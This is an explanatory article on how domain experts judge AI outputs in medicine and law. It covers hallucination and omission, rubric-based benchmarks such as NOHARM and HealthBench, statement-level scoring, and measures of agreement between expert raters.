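# How Domain Experts Check the Outputs of AI Systems

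## What it means for an expert to validate an AI output

Expert validation of artificial intelligence (AI) means asking people trained in a field to judge what an AI system produces in that field. For example, a physician reads a treatment plan that an AI system suggests, or a lawyer reads a contract that one drafts, and decides whether it is accurate and fit for its intended use. Validation can cover a single output or a system's outputs in general.

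Professionals already do a great deal of this reading. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use large language models, and that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. Lawyers work under the same expectation. Alex Smith of the software company iManage told Joanna Goodman, for a June 2026 *Law Society Gazette* article, that the lawyer handling a case is responsible for the output whether it came from an AI model or a human researcher.

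### The terms

A domain expert is a person with recognised training and practice in the field that an output concerns. *Appendix A*, a list by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of the roles that people play around AI systems, uses a broader definition that includes scholars as well as practitioners, and knowledge of an industry or a setting. The difference matters little for a drug dose but more for a hiring tool, where it is not obvious whose training is relevant.

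An AI output is anything an AI system gives its user, such as an answer, a summary of a patient's notes, a draft clause, or a mark on an X-ray. Many of the outputs experts now check are text from large language models (LLMs), which produce text in response to text. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs.

A hallucination is content that an LLM presents as fact but that is invented or has no support in its source. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare LLMs to students facing a hard exam question. When unsure, the models produce plausible false statements instead of admitting uncertainty, because both their training and the usual tests reward a guess over a blank. Many mistakes are not hallucinations. *HalluScore* (2026), a test of LLMs' answers to questions, uses the term only for unsupported facts about the world and counts any other incorrect output as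 an error. Under this distinction, a model that adds two doses incorrectly has made an error but has not hallucinated.

One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and writes an answer that cites them. The expert can then check the answer against its sources, but a citation to a real source can still be wrong. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, uses the word "misgrounded" for an answer that misreads its source or cites one that does not apply, such as a case from another jurisdiction. A lawyer would reject an answer that relies on such a case, but it may pass by a common standard in computer science because its text matches the document the system fetched.

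### Two jobs that share a name

People use "validation" for two quite different pieces of work, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One job is to judge a system before release, from a sample of its outputs. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the institute is now revising, follows an international standard in defining validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. That definition fits this job, and it means that validating a system for adult cardiology does not validate it for children.

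The Australian law firm Allens asked several LLMs 30 questions about Australian law, three times each, and had senior lawyers mark the answers out of ten. The two best performers, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, each averaged above eight on six of the 30 questions. Most of the models occasionally gave an answer that was mostly or completely wrong. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

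The other job is checking one output before anyone uses it for a patient or a client. For example, the head of research and development at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard told Goodman that the firm requires anyone who passes on work made with AI to say that they used AI and checked the output, and to be able to provide the sources.

Testing a system and checking its individual answers are not substitutes for each other. If a system answers 95 of 100 test questions correctly and a doctor consults it 20 times a day on similar cases, the doctor can expect about one wrong answer a day but can't tell from the test result which one it will be. A sample can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one answer in 100, a random sample of 100 answers will miss it more than a third of the time. Wu and colleagues raise the same problem with expert review of sampled outputs in medicine, where rare and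 severe failures matter most. They add that a system's high accuracy can make the remaining errors harder to catch because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking.

An expert who checks outputs one at a time can miss problems that are visible only across many outputs. If a system treats one group of patients slightly worse than another, for example, a doctor may find nothing to correct in any single output.

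### True, relevant and complete

Accuracy is the most familiar thing to check. NIST adopts a definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". In medicine and law, checkers often have to rely on accepted values. A group of experts usually decides which answer to accept as correct, and this answer is called the reference standard.

An accurate output can still omit something important or fail to suit the patient, so *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a test of 38 LLMs on 2,756 real cases from online medical communities, scores several qualities separately. Accuracy means that the response contains only correct facts, in line with current medical consensus. Completeness means that it includes all the clinically important information the patient needs to be safe. Context awareness, which is close to what a lay reader would call relevance,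 means that the response fits the patient's history, location and constraints, and that the model asks for missing information. The best model in the test, GPT-5.2, had an error rate of 38% on accuracy and close to 50% on both completeness and context awareness.

Relevance is the hardest of these to grasp without an example. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) describes a person who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An AI system could answer that Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals. That statement is true and correctly cited, but the next provision, 4(a)(1)(B), applies here because the Department is a federal agency, and it allows 60 days. Someone who reads the answer on day 40 may abandon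 an appeal they could still file.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose that a legal claim should pass only if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the situation at hand, is current, and has the authority that the answer gives it (a dissenting opinion, for example, appears in law reports but is not binding). They tried the scheme on 18 answers that they wrote themselves to bring out such failures. The trial shows that a checker can distinguish a source that is merely real and on topic from one that applies to the situation, but it cannot show how often AI systems in use confuse the two.

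The medical equivalent can be harder to spot. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient who comes to the emergency department with severe symptoms, frequently misses routine visits, and has never followed up a referral to oncology. The obvious response, a reminder to book the appointment, would contain nothing false, but the patient may be unable to act on it because they live far from the clinic, have no transport or childcare, or cannot take time off work. An expert could find the fault in the legal case by looking up the rule, but here the doctor has to know the patient's circumstances or think to ask about them, because they won't be in a textbook and might not be in the medical record.

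Some evidence suggests that such failures are common. Yan and colleagues took the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of several leading models and had GPT-4.1 classify what went wrong. In 35–48% of the failures, the model neglected the patient's details. In another 22–32%, it applied guidelines too rigidly, giving advice that was "theoretically correct but clinically inappropriate." Hallucinations and gaps in knowledge each made up roughly 8% or less. Because a language model classified the failures, and only in the worst cases, the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, a reviewer who looks only for invented facts would probably miss most of the problems in those answers.

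A second, independent way to classify mistakes is by whether they are errors of commission or omission. An output makes an error of commission when it states or recommends something wrong, and an error of omission when it leaves out something it should have contained. To show how much harm omissions can do, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser that never recommends anything. This adviser never says anything false, but it carried the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems in their main comparison. A checker can notice a wrong statement by reading the output, but to notice an omission, they need some idea beforehand of what the output should contain.

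The error categories can overlap. One lawyer might call the 30-day answer irrelevant to the case, and another might say it omits the 60-day exception. Both would be right, so a tally of errors by type depends partly on which category the reviewer chooses.

### Where experts enter a system's life

NIST lists domain experts among the people who design, deploy, operate and monitor AI systems, and expects these experts to help interpret test results. Their work can begin before there is anything to test, when they set out what a good answer must contain and what the system must never do. *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)* (Gren and Dobslaw, 2026) gives the example of personnel specialists who would forbid a system to offer certain interpretations of policy, even accurate ones, without a warning to consult a specialist, a rule that a software engineer would have no reason to think of.

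Experts can also validate outputs by writing the test used to score them. Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from 100 real consultations in which one physician had asked a specialist for advice. The benchmark lists 4,249 actions that a physician might take, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic, rather than a single correct answer for each case. Specialists rated every action for how far its benefit outweighs its harm, giving 12,747 ratings in total. Developers can then score a new model against these ratings without consulting the specialists again, but any mistake the panel made becomes part of the standard used to judge the model.

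Someone also has to score the outputs, usually against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The lawyers at Allens gave up to five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity, and an answer with even one fictitious citation got no marks for citations. Their knowledge of Australian law helped on a question about gene-editing patents, where nearly all the responses referred to the "doctrine of equivalents", which is part of patent law in the United States and the United Kingdom but not in Australia.

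Checking only the final output may not be enough for AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps and use other software along the way. *VITAL* (2026), a validation scheme for agents in drug development, also covers the intermediate steps, tool use and hand-offs, because a bad step can lead to a plausible but incorrect result.

Once a system is in use, experts review individual outputs. In law, David Howorth of the contract software company Avvoka, whom Goodman quotes, worries more about a real, plausible clause that is wrong for the matter at hand than about invented cases, which attract the most attention. He thinks invented cases are easy to check because a rule either exists or it doesn't.

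Auditing comes last and reviews outputs that people have already relied on. NIST includes tracking reported errors and periodic recalibration by subject experts in this step. Audits matter more in some kinds of work than in others. An opponent in court has every reason to look up a citation, but Smith points out in Goodman's article that a mistake in a contract may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

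### One published scheme

The Expert Validation Framework, which Gren and Dobslaw published in January 2026, combines most of these points into a four-stage process for organisations that build their own AI tools. Experts first specify the system's scope and the standard its answers must meet. They then organise the documents it will draw on. In the third stage, which Gren and Dobslaw call Socratic testing, the AI proposes test cases, the experts correct and add to them, and the team revises the system and tests again, typically for three to five rounds. Early rounds tend to expose major faults such as missing sources, and later rounds deal with tone, caveats and unusual cases. After release, experts make spot-checks and review users' complaints, and each new fault becomes a new test case. At every stage, the technical staff may not overrule the experts on what is correct in the experts'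 field.

Gren and Dobslaw's framework is a proposal that draws on early deployments, some of them in personnel departments, and they state that it needs further implementation and assessment. They report that converting untidy Word files into a cleaner format substantially improved one system's answers, but they give no figure and do not compare error rates with those of a system built another way. The framework also deals mainly with the system as a whole. An employee who asks about parental leave gets the answer directly, and an expert may see it later in a spot-check or never.

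Its central rule, that the experts have the last word on correctness, makes sense only if their judgement is reliable enough. Gren and Dobslaw themselves found that senior experts often interpreted the same policy in conflicting ways. How often do experts miss errors or reject sound answers, and when does their review improve on the AI alone? Does the quality of the checks depend on the number of experts, their profession or their background? Does a more diverse workforce build less biased AI, as many hope?

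## How experts score an output for accuracy, relevance and omissions

To compare AI systems, researchers have to turn experts' opinions of the systems' answers into scores. The four main ways are to ask experts to mark the whole answer, choose between two answers, judge each statement separately, or check the answer against a rubric written for that case. A method that exposes invented sources may not reveal a missing treatment, and different methods can rank the same models differently.

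### Marking the whole answer

Experts can give an output a single overall mark, as they would in an exam. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave three LLMs 21 essay questions from Japan's bar examination, using three kinds of prompt, and had seven legal experts from a university law faculty mark the 189 answers out of 100. Each expert marked one subject and judged each answer as a whole, including whether it identified the legal issues, applied the law to the facts and argued clearly. The average mark was 25.6, and a real candidate who scores below 25 fails outright. The models were GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, all from 2024 or early 2025, so these marks are a poor guide to current systems.

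The study is still useful because a law graduate then labelled every mention of a statute or precedent (an earlier court decision) in the same answers as genuine or hallucinated. A mention counted as hallucinated if it did not match a real source, or if what the answer quoted contradicted the original. The graduate labelled 14.8% of the 2,575 statute mentions and 66.9% of the 441 precedent mentions as hallucinated.

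The models with higher marks also had a larger share of false citations. When the prompt contained only the question, o3 averaged 29.8 marks, Claude 3 Opus 22.3 and GPT-4o 16.2, but 34.7% of o3's citations were false, compared with 14.6% for Claude 3 Opus and 11.7% for GPT-4o. o3 also made 681 citations to GPT-4o's 103, which may have made its answers look better argued. The graduate found 676 false citations across all the answers, but only seven of the markers' optional comments concerned invented sources. The markers were judging each answer as a whole, so this is little evidence of carelessness, but it shows how easily an overall mark can fail to reflect false details.

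Length can also distort the score. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to patients' questions, a third of them written by doctors and the rest by GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. When the physicians rated whole answers for correctness, the doctors' answers averaged 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.92 and 0.93 for the two models. When they rated single sentences, the doctors' answers averaged 0.99. The doctors had written shorter answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for substance. But the physicians may instead have marked short answers down for leaving something out, which they couldn't judge from a single sentence.

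### Choosing between two answers

Someone who can't decide whether an answer deserves six or seven out of ten may still find it easy to say which of two answers is better. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, showed 149 American physicians pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties. Most of the questions were ones physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical AI tool. The raters did not know which systems had written the answers. For each pair, they judged which answer was more accurate, more useful, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete, and could call the two about equal.

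Feng and colleagues scored each system by subtracting the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, GPT-5.5 scored −21.1, and both Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored close to zero.

These scores have no pass mark, so a system can win most of its comparisons and still be unsafe if its rivals are worse. Physicians rated Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about equally accurate in roughly 45% of their comparisons, and such a tie could mean that both answers were right or that both left out the same urgent referral. Scores also varied with answer length. GPT-5.5, which usually gave the shorter answer, scored −23.2 for accuracy when its answer was shorter and +2.1 when it was longer.

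The time experts spend on a comparison varies widely. The median physician in the OpenEvidence study submitted a rating after 127 seconds. *GDPval* (2025) tested AI systems on real work tasks from many occupations. Its experts compared whole pieces of finished work and took over an hour for each comparison, but still agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

The scoring method may also help explain a heated public debate, described by Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, over whether general or specialised AI models do better in medicine. Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues had 12 physicians score each answer on its own, on a four-point scale, and the general models scored higher. Feng and colleagues had answers compared side by side, and the specialised tool did better. But their study also used different questions and matched raters to their specialties. OpenEvidence supplied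 most of the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, though the researchers who analysed the data had no affiliation with the company. With so many differences, nobody can yet tell how much the scoring method contributed.

### Judging one statement at a time

Many lawyers seem to check work sentence by sentence, unprompted by researchers. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review another lawyer's output. One reads the answer beside the contract and compares each sentence with the relevant clause. Another starts from the contract and, if it contains five exceptions, expects to find all five in the answer. A third first checks whether the answer addresses the question, then opens each citation, searches the contract by keyword for anything missing, and finally scrolls through the whole document. The fourth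 also considers how separate provisions and definitions affect one another. The sample is small, but the lawyers' accounts share a method of checking each assertion against the source and then looking for gaps.

Enguehard and colleagues, who work at the legal software company Robin AI and at Amazon Web Services, turned these habits into a scoring scheme. The reviewer splits an answer into self-contained statements and tags each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant. Anything important that the answer left out becomes an extra entry, tagged as missing. Four scores follow from the counts:

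- Correctness = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)
- Precision = correct ÷ (correct + irrelevant)
- Recall = correct ÷ (correct + missing)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when an answer includes material that should not be there, and recall falls when it omits material that should be. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and stays close to the lower one, so a system can't get a high F1 by saying almost nothing or by including everything that might be relevant.

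In one example, the answer to a question about a contract's payment terms states that the terms depend on a schedule, that an invoiced customer has 45 days to pay, and that the order form may specify otherwise. The reviewer tagged the first two statements as correct and the third as irrelevant, and added one missing point, that the supplier may suspend services if the customer pays late. Correctness is therefore 2/2, or 1, and precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3, or 0.67.

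The "irrelevant" tag is debatable, because a customer whose order form sets a 30-day deadline would want to know that the order form can override the 45 days. If the reviewer had tagged that statement as correct, F1 would have risen to 0.86. Incorrect statements affect only the correctness score, so an answer could contain several false statements and still have a perfect F1. Anyone using the scheme therefore has to look at both scores.

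Scoring an answer in pieces helps experts agree on whether it is correct, but not on whether it is relevant. When two legal experts reviewed answers to 150 contract questions, their agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 with an ordinary five-point scale to 0.88 when they scored each statement separately, while their agreement on relevance only went from 0.53 to 0.54. Bologna and colleagues found a larger difference in medicine, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for sentences, but agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. This is probably because a reviewer can check a factual sentence against a textbook, but has to judge its relevance from the question and the surrounding text.

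Sentence-by-sentence review also takes longer. The physicians took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for an overall rating, even though they rated only six sentences. Rating three sentences instead of six gave similar results in about half the time. This is enough for a researcher who wants a system's average score, but not for a doctor checking one answer for one patient, because the only dangerous sentence may be one that nobody checked. Rating sentences separately can also miss an error when two sentences are each acceptable alone but together give the wrong dose.

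### Why readers miss omissions

A missing test is harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong dose, because the sentences that are on the page can all be true, relevant and well sourced. If the answer looks finished, a busy reader has little reason to work out independently what else it should contain.

The physicians who rated answers to patients' questions had great trouble judging omissions. When they judged whether a whole answer mentioned the risks it should have, their agreement was only 0.24. Bologna and colleagues attribute this to the need to reason about what the answer should have stated, and suggest that a checklist of risks might help.

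Some evidence suggests that lists help. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) drew up 1,924 "must-have statements" for 200 medical questions, each stating a single fact that an adequate answer needs. Medical experts then checked 800 LLM answers for each fact on the relevant list. On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.74 on whether a required fact was present and 0.51 on whether the statements in an answer were true. With a list, finding omissions became the more consistent of the two tasks. The studies used different statistics and judged different things, so the improvement from 0.24 to 0.74 is only suggestive.

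The same lists revealed omissions that a reviewer would miss even after opening every citation and confirming every sentence. When a RAG system fetched documents that lacked a required fact, the small model Llama-3.1-8B included that fact 39.4% of the time, down from 46.7% when it answered from memory. Fetching documents seems to have led it to leave out facts it would otherwise have included.

Omissions are easier for lawyers to find when they review a contract, because the contract limits what the answer could have left out. Doctors have no single document that lists everything a particular patient needs, so someone has to write that list.

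### Writing a rubric for each case

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this idea on a large scale. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company worked with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The developers produced the test's 5,000 health conversations partly with AI and partly by having people try to make models fail. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the responses, roughly ten for each conversation. An LLM scores each response by deciding which criteria it meets.

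Each criterion is worth a set number of points, which can be negative. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles and whose doctor wants to start her on insulin. A response earns 5 points for explaining why she may need insulin, 7 for explaining how to monitor her safety, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. The score is the total divided by the 22 positive points available.

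A response that omits the safety instructions therefore drops to 15 out of 22, or 68%, even if every sentence in it is true. Completeness is the most common subject of HealthBench's criteria, at 39%, ahead of accuracy at 33%. Points earned on some criteria can also offset points lost on others. A response that meets all four positive criteria but invents a clinical fact still scores 14 out of 22, or 64%, even though the invention could harm a patient who acted on it.

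A rubric also depends on its author's idea of a good answer. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared rubrics that different clinicians had written for the same cases by using each to rank the same ten AI outputs. Across seven experiments, typical agreement between two clinicians' rankings ranged from 0.38 to 0.57, on a measure where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Leaving ties aside, two rubrics put a given pair of outputs in the same order about 70–80% of the time. Feng and colleagues prefer side-by-side comparison partly because a rubric's author has to decide in advance what makes an answer good. They cite a 2026 study, JudgmentBench, as evidence that comparison is more accurate in expert fields. However, a rubric can reveal an omission that both answers share, which comparison cannot do.

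### Building the NOHARM benchmark

Wu and colleagues took the rubric method further than most with their NOHARM benchmark. They selected 149 candidate cases in ten specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and neurology, from 4,356 electronic consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford Health Care. Physicians changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then reviewed each case and its recommendations, and a case stayed in only if all of them approved it. This left 100 base cases, ten for each specialty.

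Specialists also chose ten small changes to each case that should not change the right advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. The resulting 1,000 variants test whether irrelevant details cause a model to make errors.

To build the rubric, Wu and colleagues asked eight LLMs to propose good and bad actions for every case, and got 17,278 suggestions. They merged duplicates, and physicians checked that each remaining action was clinically plausible, which left 4,249. Three physicians then rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, giving the benchmark 12,747 ratings. The panel had 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists.

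The rating scale combines two older tools, the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method and the World Health Organization (WHO) definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm to patients. In the RAND/UCLA method, raters use a scale from 1 to 9 to judge whether an action's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, leaving cost aside. On the combined scale, a doctor should take any action rated 7 to 9, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A doctor should not take an action rated 1 to 3, so recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean it is uncertain whether the doctor should take the action.

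The further an action's rating is from the middle of the scale, the more severe the error. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 could cause severe harm, ratings of 8 and 2 mean moderate harm, and ratings of 7 and 3 mean mild harm. An error counts as severe only if all three raters put it in that category.

A model receives the case as plain text and writes a free-form plan. An LLM then matches the plan to the rubric. Running a large model through the whole test costs about $125 to $400, according to ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the benchmark's public test kit.

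### A worked example

The case and ratings here are invented, but the arithmetic follows the benchmark's rules. A family doctor asks an AI system about a 66-year-old man with newly discovered iron-deficiency anaemia. The patient is tired but stable, and his haemoglobin is 10 grams per decilitre. The system replies, "Start iron tablets, repeat the blood count in four weeks, and arrange a blood transfusion." The transfusion is unnecessary and carries risks. The reply also leaves out any check for internal bleeding, which in a man of this age could come from bowel cancer.

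NOHARM gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24.

| Action | Panel's rating | Weight | In the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer for endoscopy to look for bleeding | 9 (appropriate) | 24 | No |
| Start iron tablets | 8 (appropriate) | 8 | Yes |
| Repeat the blood count | 7 (appropriate) | 1 | Yes |
| Arrange a blood transfusion | 2 (inappropriate) | 8 | Yes |

In NOHARM, precision is the weighted share of the reply's recommendations that the panel considered appropriate. The appropriate ones, the iron tablets and the blood count, have a combined weight of 8 + 1 = 9. All the reply's recommendations together have a weight of 8 + 1 + 8 = 17, so precision is 9/17, or 0.53.

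Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the reply included. The appropriate actions have a total weight of 24 + 8 + 1 = 33, and the ones the reply included have a weight of 9, so recall is 9/33, or 0.27.

The severity-weighted F1 is 2 × 0.53 × 0.27 ÷ (0.53 + 0.27) = 0.36. Without the weights, the F1 would be 0.67, because two of the reply's three recommendations were right and it included two of the three necessary actions. The weights lower the score because the one missing action matters more than everything else on the list.

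If a reviewer deletes the transfusion and changes nothing else, precision rises to 1 but F1 rises only to 0.43. If the reviewer instead leaves the transfusion in and adds the missing referral, F1 rises to 0.89. Yet someone reading the reply is more likely to notice the mistaken transfusion than the missing referral.

A reply gets half credit for an action it only partly covers, such as the right drug at the wrong dose, and actions in the uncertain band carry one-third weight.

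Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and chose one that kept the ranking of models stable, so the weights don't measure how much worse one harm is than another. An F1 of 0.36 is therefore useful mainly for comparison with another system's score on the same cases.

### What NOHARM found

The main comparison covered 20 LLMs and four clinical RAG tools. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained at least one error that could cause severe harm. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates, with no statistically significant differences among them. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and nearly every system had lower recall than precision.

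One of the benchmark's examples shows a severe error. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the infusion more slowly, with preventive medication. Its plan included careful monitoring and a warning about the risk of a worse reaction, so a hurried reader might well have found it thorough.

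The imaginary adviser that recommends nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. All of its errors are omissions, so only about 37% of the cases contain an action that would be severely harmful to omit. In the rest, only a bad recommendation can be a severe error. A system with severe errors in 24.6% of cases, most of them omissions, is therefore doing worse than that figure suggests, because it probably omits a critical action in around half of the cases that require one.

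All the systems also did worse on the variants, although the added details should have changed nothing. Instructions to be thorough improved the general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical tools, which probably have such instructions built in. Some of the omissions the benchmark counts may therefore result from a model's estimate of how thorough an answer the doctor wants.

The percentages can't be read directly as rates of harm to patients, partly because the scoring assumes that a doctor follows the plan exactly and adds nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the LLM that does the matching often counts an action as omitted when the plan only implies it, and that many omissions involve counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might well provide without being told. The specialists who set the standard mostly work in academic medical centres, and the cases are puzzling outpatient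 problems rather than emergencies or routine visits.

The rubric can also miss harmful recommendations. Precision counts only recommendations that match one of the 4,249 listed actions, so a harmful recommendation that isn't on the list doesn't lower a model's score. The list began with suggestions from eight LLMs, the latest of them GPT-5, and a newer model may make mistakes that weren't among those suggestions.

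## When experts disagree about what is correct

Researchers score an AI system by comparing its outputs with what experts consider correct. If two physicians disagree about whether an answer should have included a referral, one may consider the answer complete while the other sees a serious omission. Often nothing else can settle the disagreement, because the experts' judgement is the reference standard. Researchers therefore measure how far experts agree with one another. Low agreement means that a system's score depends partly on who marked it. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right, since they may all share a mistake.

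### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of outputs on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be high by chance when nearly every output is good. Two reviewers who each passed 94% of outputs at random would still agree about 89% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that the reviewers could have achieved beyond chance:

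κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two reviewers check 100 outputs, with these results:

| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A passes | 90 | 4 |
| Reviewer A fails | 4 | 2 |

Two reviewers each pass 94 of the same 100 outputs and fail six. They agree on 92 outputs, so raw agreement is 92%. If their verdicts were unrelated, the chance of both passing an output would be 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, and the chance of both failing it would be 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036. Chance agreement is the sum, about 88.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

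Kappa is this low because errors are rare. The reviewers would agree on 88.7% of the outputs by chance, which leaves little room for them to do better, and each split verdict lowers their agreement by a large share of that margin. If about half the outputs were faulty, and the reviewers both passed 46, both failed 46 and split on eight, raw agreement would still be 92%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84.

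The low kappa in the example is a fair warning, although some statisticians see such a low value as a flaw in the measure. The reviewers agreed on only two of the ten outputs that at least one of them failed. Anyone who relies on experts to catch rare errors should care more about that than about the 90 outputs that both reviewers passed. Still, this kappa is fragile because it depends heavily on those ten outputs. If the reviewers had both failed two of the eight outputs they split on, it would have been 0.54.

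Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, it also comes to 0.29. Alpha works with any number of reviewers and with missing ratings, and it can treat the difference between a 4 and a 5 as smaller than the difference between a 1 and a 5.

Rare verdicts affect both kappa and alpha in real studies. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who graded LLMs' answers had raw agreement of 80–89% but kappas of only 0.56–0.66. The gap was widest for the two models that got the fewest answers right. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Alpha fell below zero for four models whose behaviour hardly varied, although the raters agreed more about those models than about any others.

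Researchers often call a kappa of 0.21–0.40 "fair" and one of 0.61–0.80 "substantial". These bands come from the statisticians Landis and Koch and are arbitrary, as *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* acknowledges while using them. A kappa or alpha is much easier to interpret when reported with the raw agreement and the share of outputs that failed.

### Why physicians disagreed in HealthBench

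*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. In each verdict, a physician decided whether an LLM response met a single criterion. The verdicts cover 29,511 pairs of a response and a criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs. Since 77% of the verdicts were "met", two verdicts picked at random would differ about 35% of the time. Alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore a little under 0.4.

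Borgohain and Mariathas then found that differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts and differences between criteria explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained.

The percentages describe the verdicts ("met" or "not met"), not the disagreements, so the last figure, 81.8%, is not the share of disagreement that nobody can explain. Some of it, about a quarter by a rough calculation from the disagreement rate, is there because one response meets a criterion and another doesn't, with both physicians agreeing each time. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement directly, the criterion explained only 3.6–6.9%, so rewriting a few troublesome criteria would probably not help much. They also found it hard to predict which cases would split the physicians. A model that used the full text of each case did no better than chance.

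Missing information was one of the few things that made a clear difference to how often graders disagreed. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty (an odds ratio of 2.55). Where the medicine was unsettled but nothing was missing, graders disagreed on 13.4% of cases, about the same as with no uncertainty.

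Of HealthBench's seven themes, graders disagreed most often on cases about seeking context (30.0%) and least often on cases about expressing uncertainty (19.2%). This is surprising, because one would expect doctors to disagree most where medicine has no settled answer. A possible explanation is that physicians can agree that a question is unsettled, and then easily check whether the response states this. But if someone asks for the dose of a painkiller without mentioning their age or kidney function, one grader may assume a healthy adult and pass the answer, while another fails it for not asking.

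### Level noise and pattern noise

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation in professional judgements and distinguishes several kinds. Level noise is a difference in overall severity, as when one physician marks everything harder than a colleague. Pattern noise is a difference in how people react to particular cases. Two physicians may fail the same number of responses, but one is strict about drug doses and the other about missing warnings. Occasion noise arises when the same person judges the same case differently on another day.

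Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 2.4% that depends on the physician as level noise, which is so small that finding and retraining the harshest markers would achieve little. When they removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The rest of the disagreement must be pattern noise or occasion noise, but no physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can separate the two. Occasion noise may be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists looked again at cases of atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

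Level noise, the difference between raters' average scores, can be large. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 LLM responses to invented messages about mental health on eight five-point scales. On the scale for how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI system, the most lenient psychiatrist averaged 3.8 and the strictest 2.1. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was −0.20 on this scale. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, and a constant gap between raters is enough to push alpha below zero, so the negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders.

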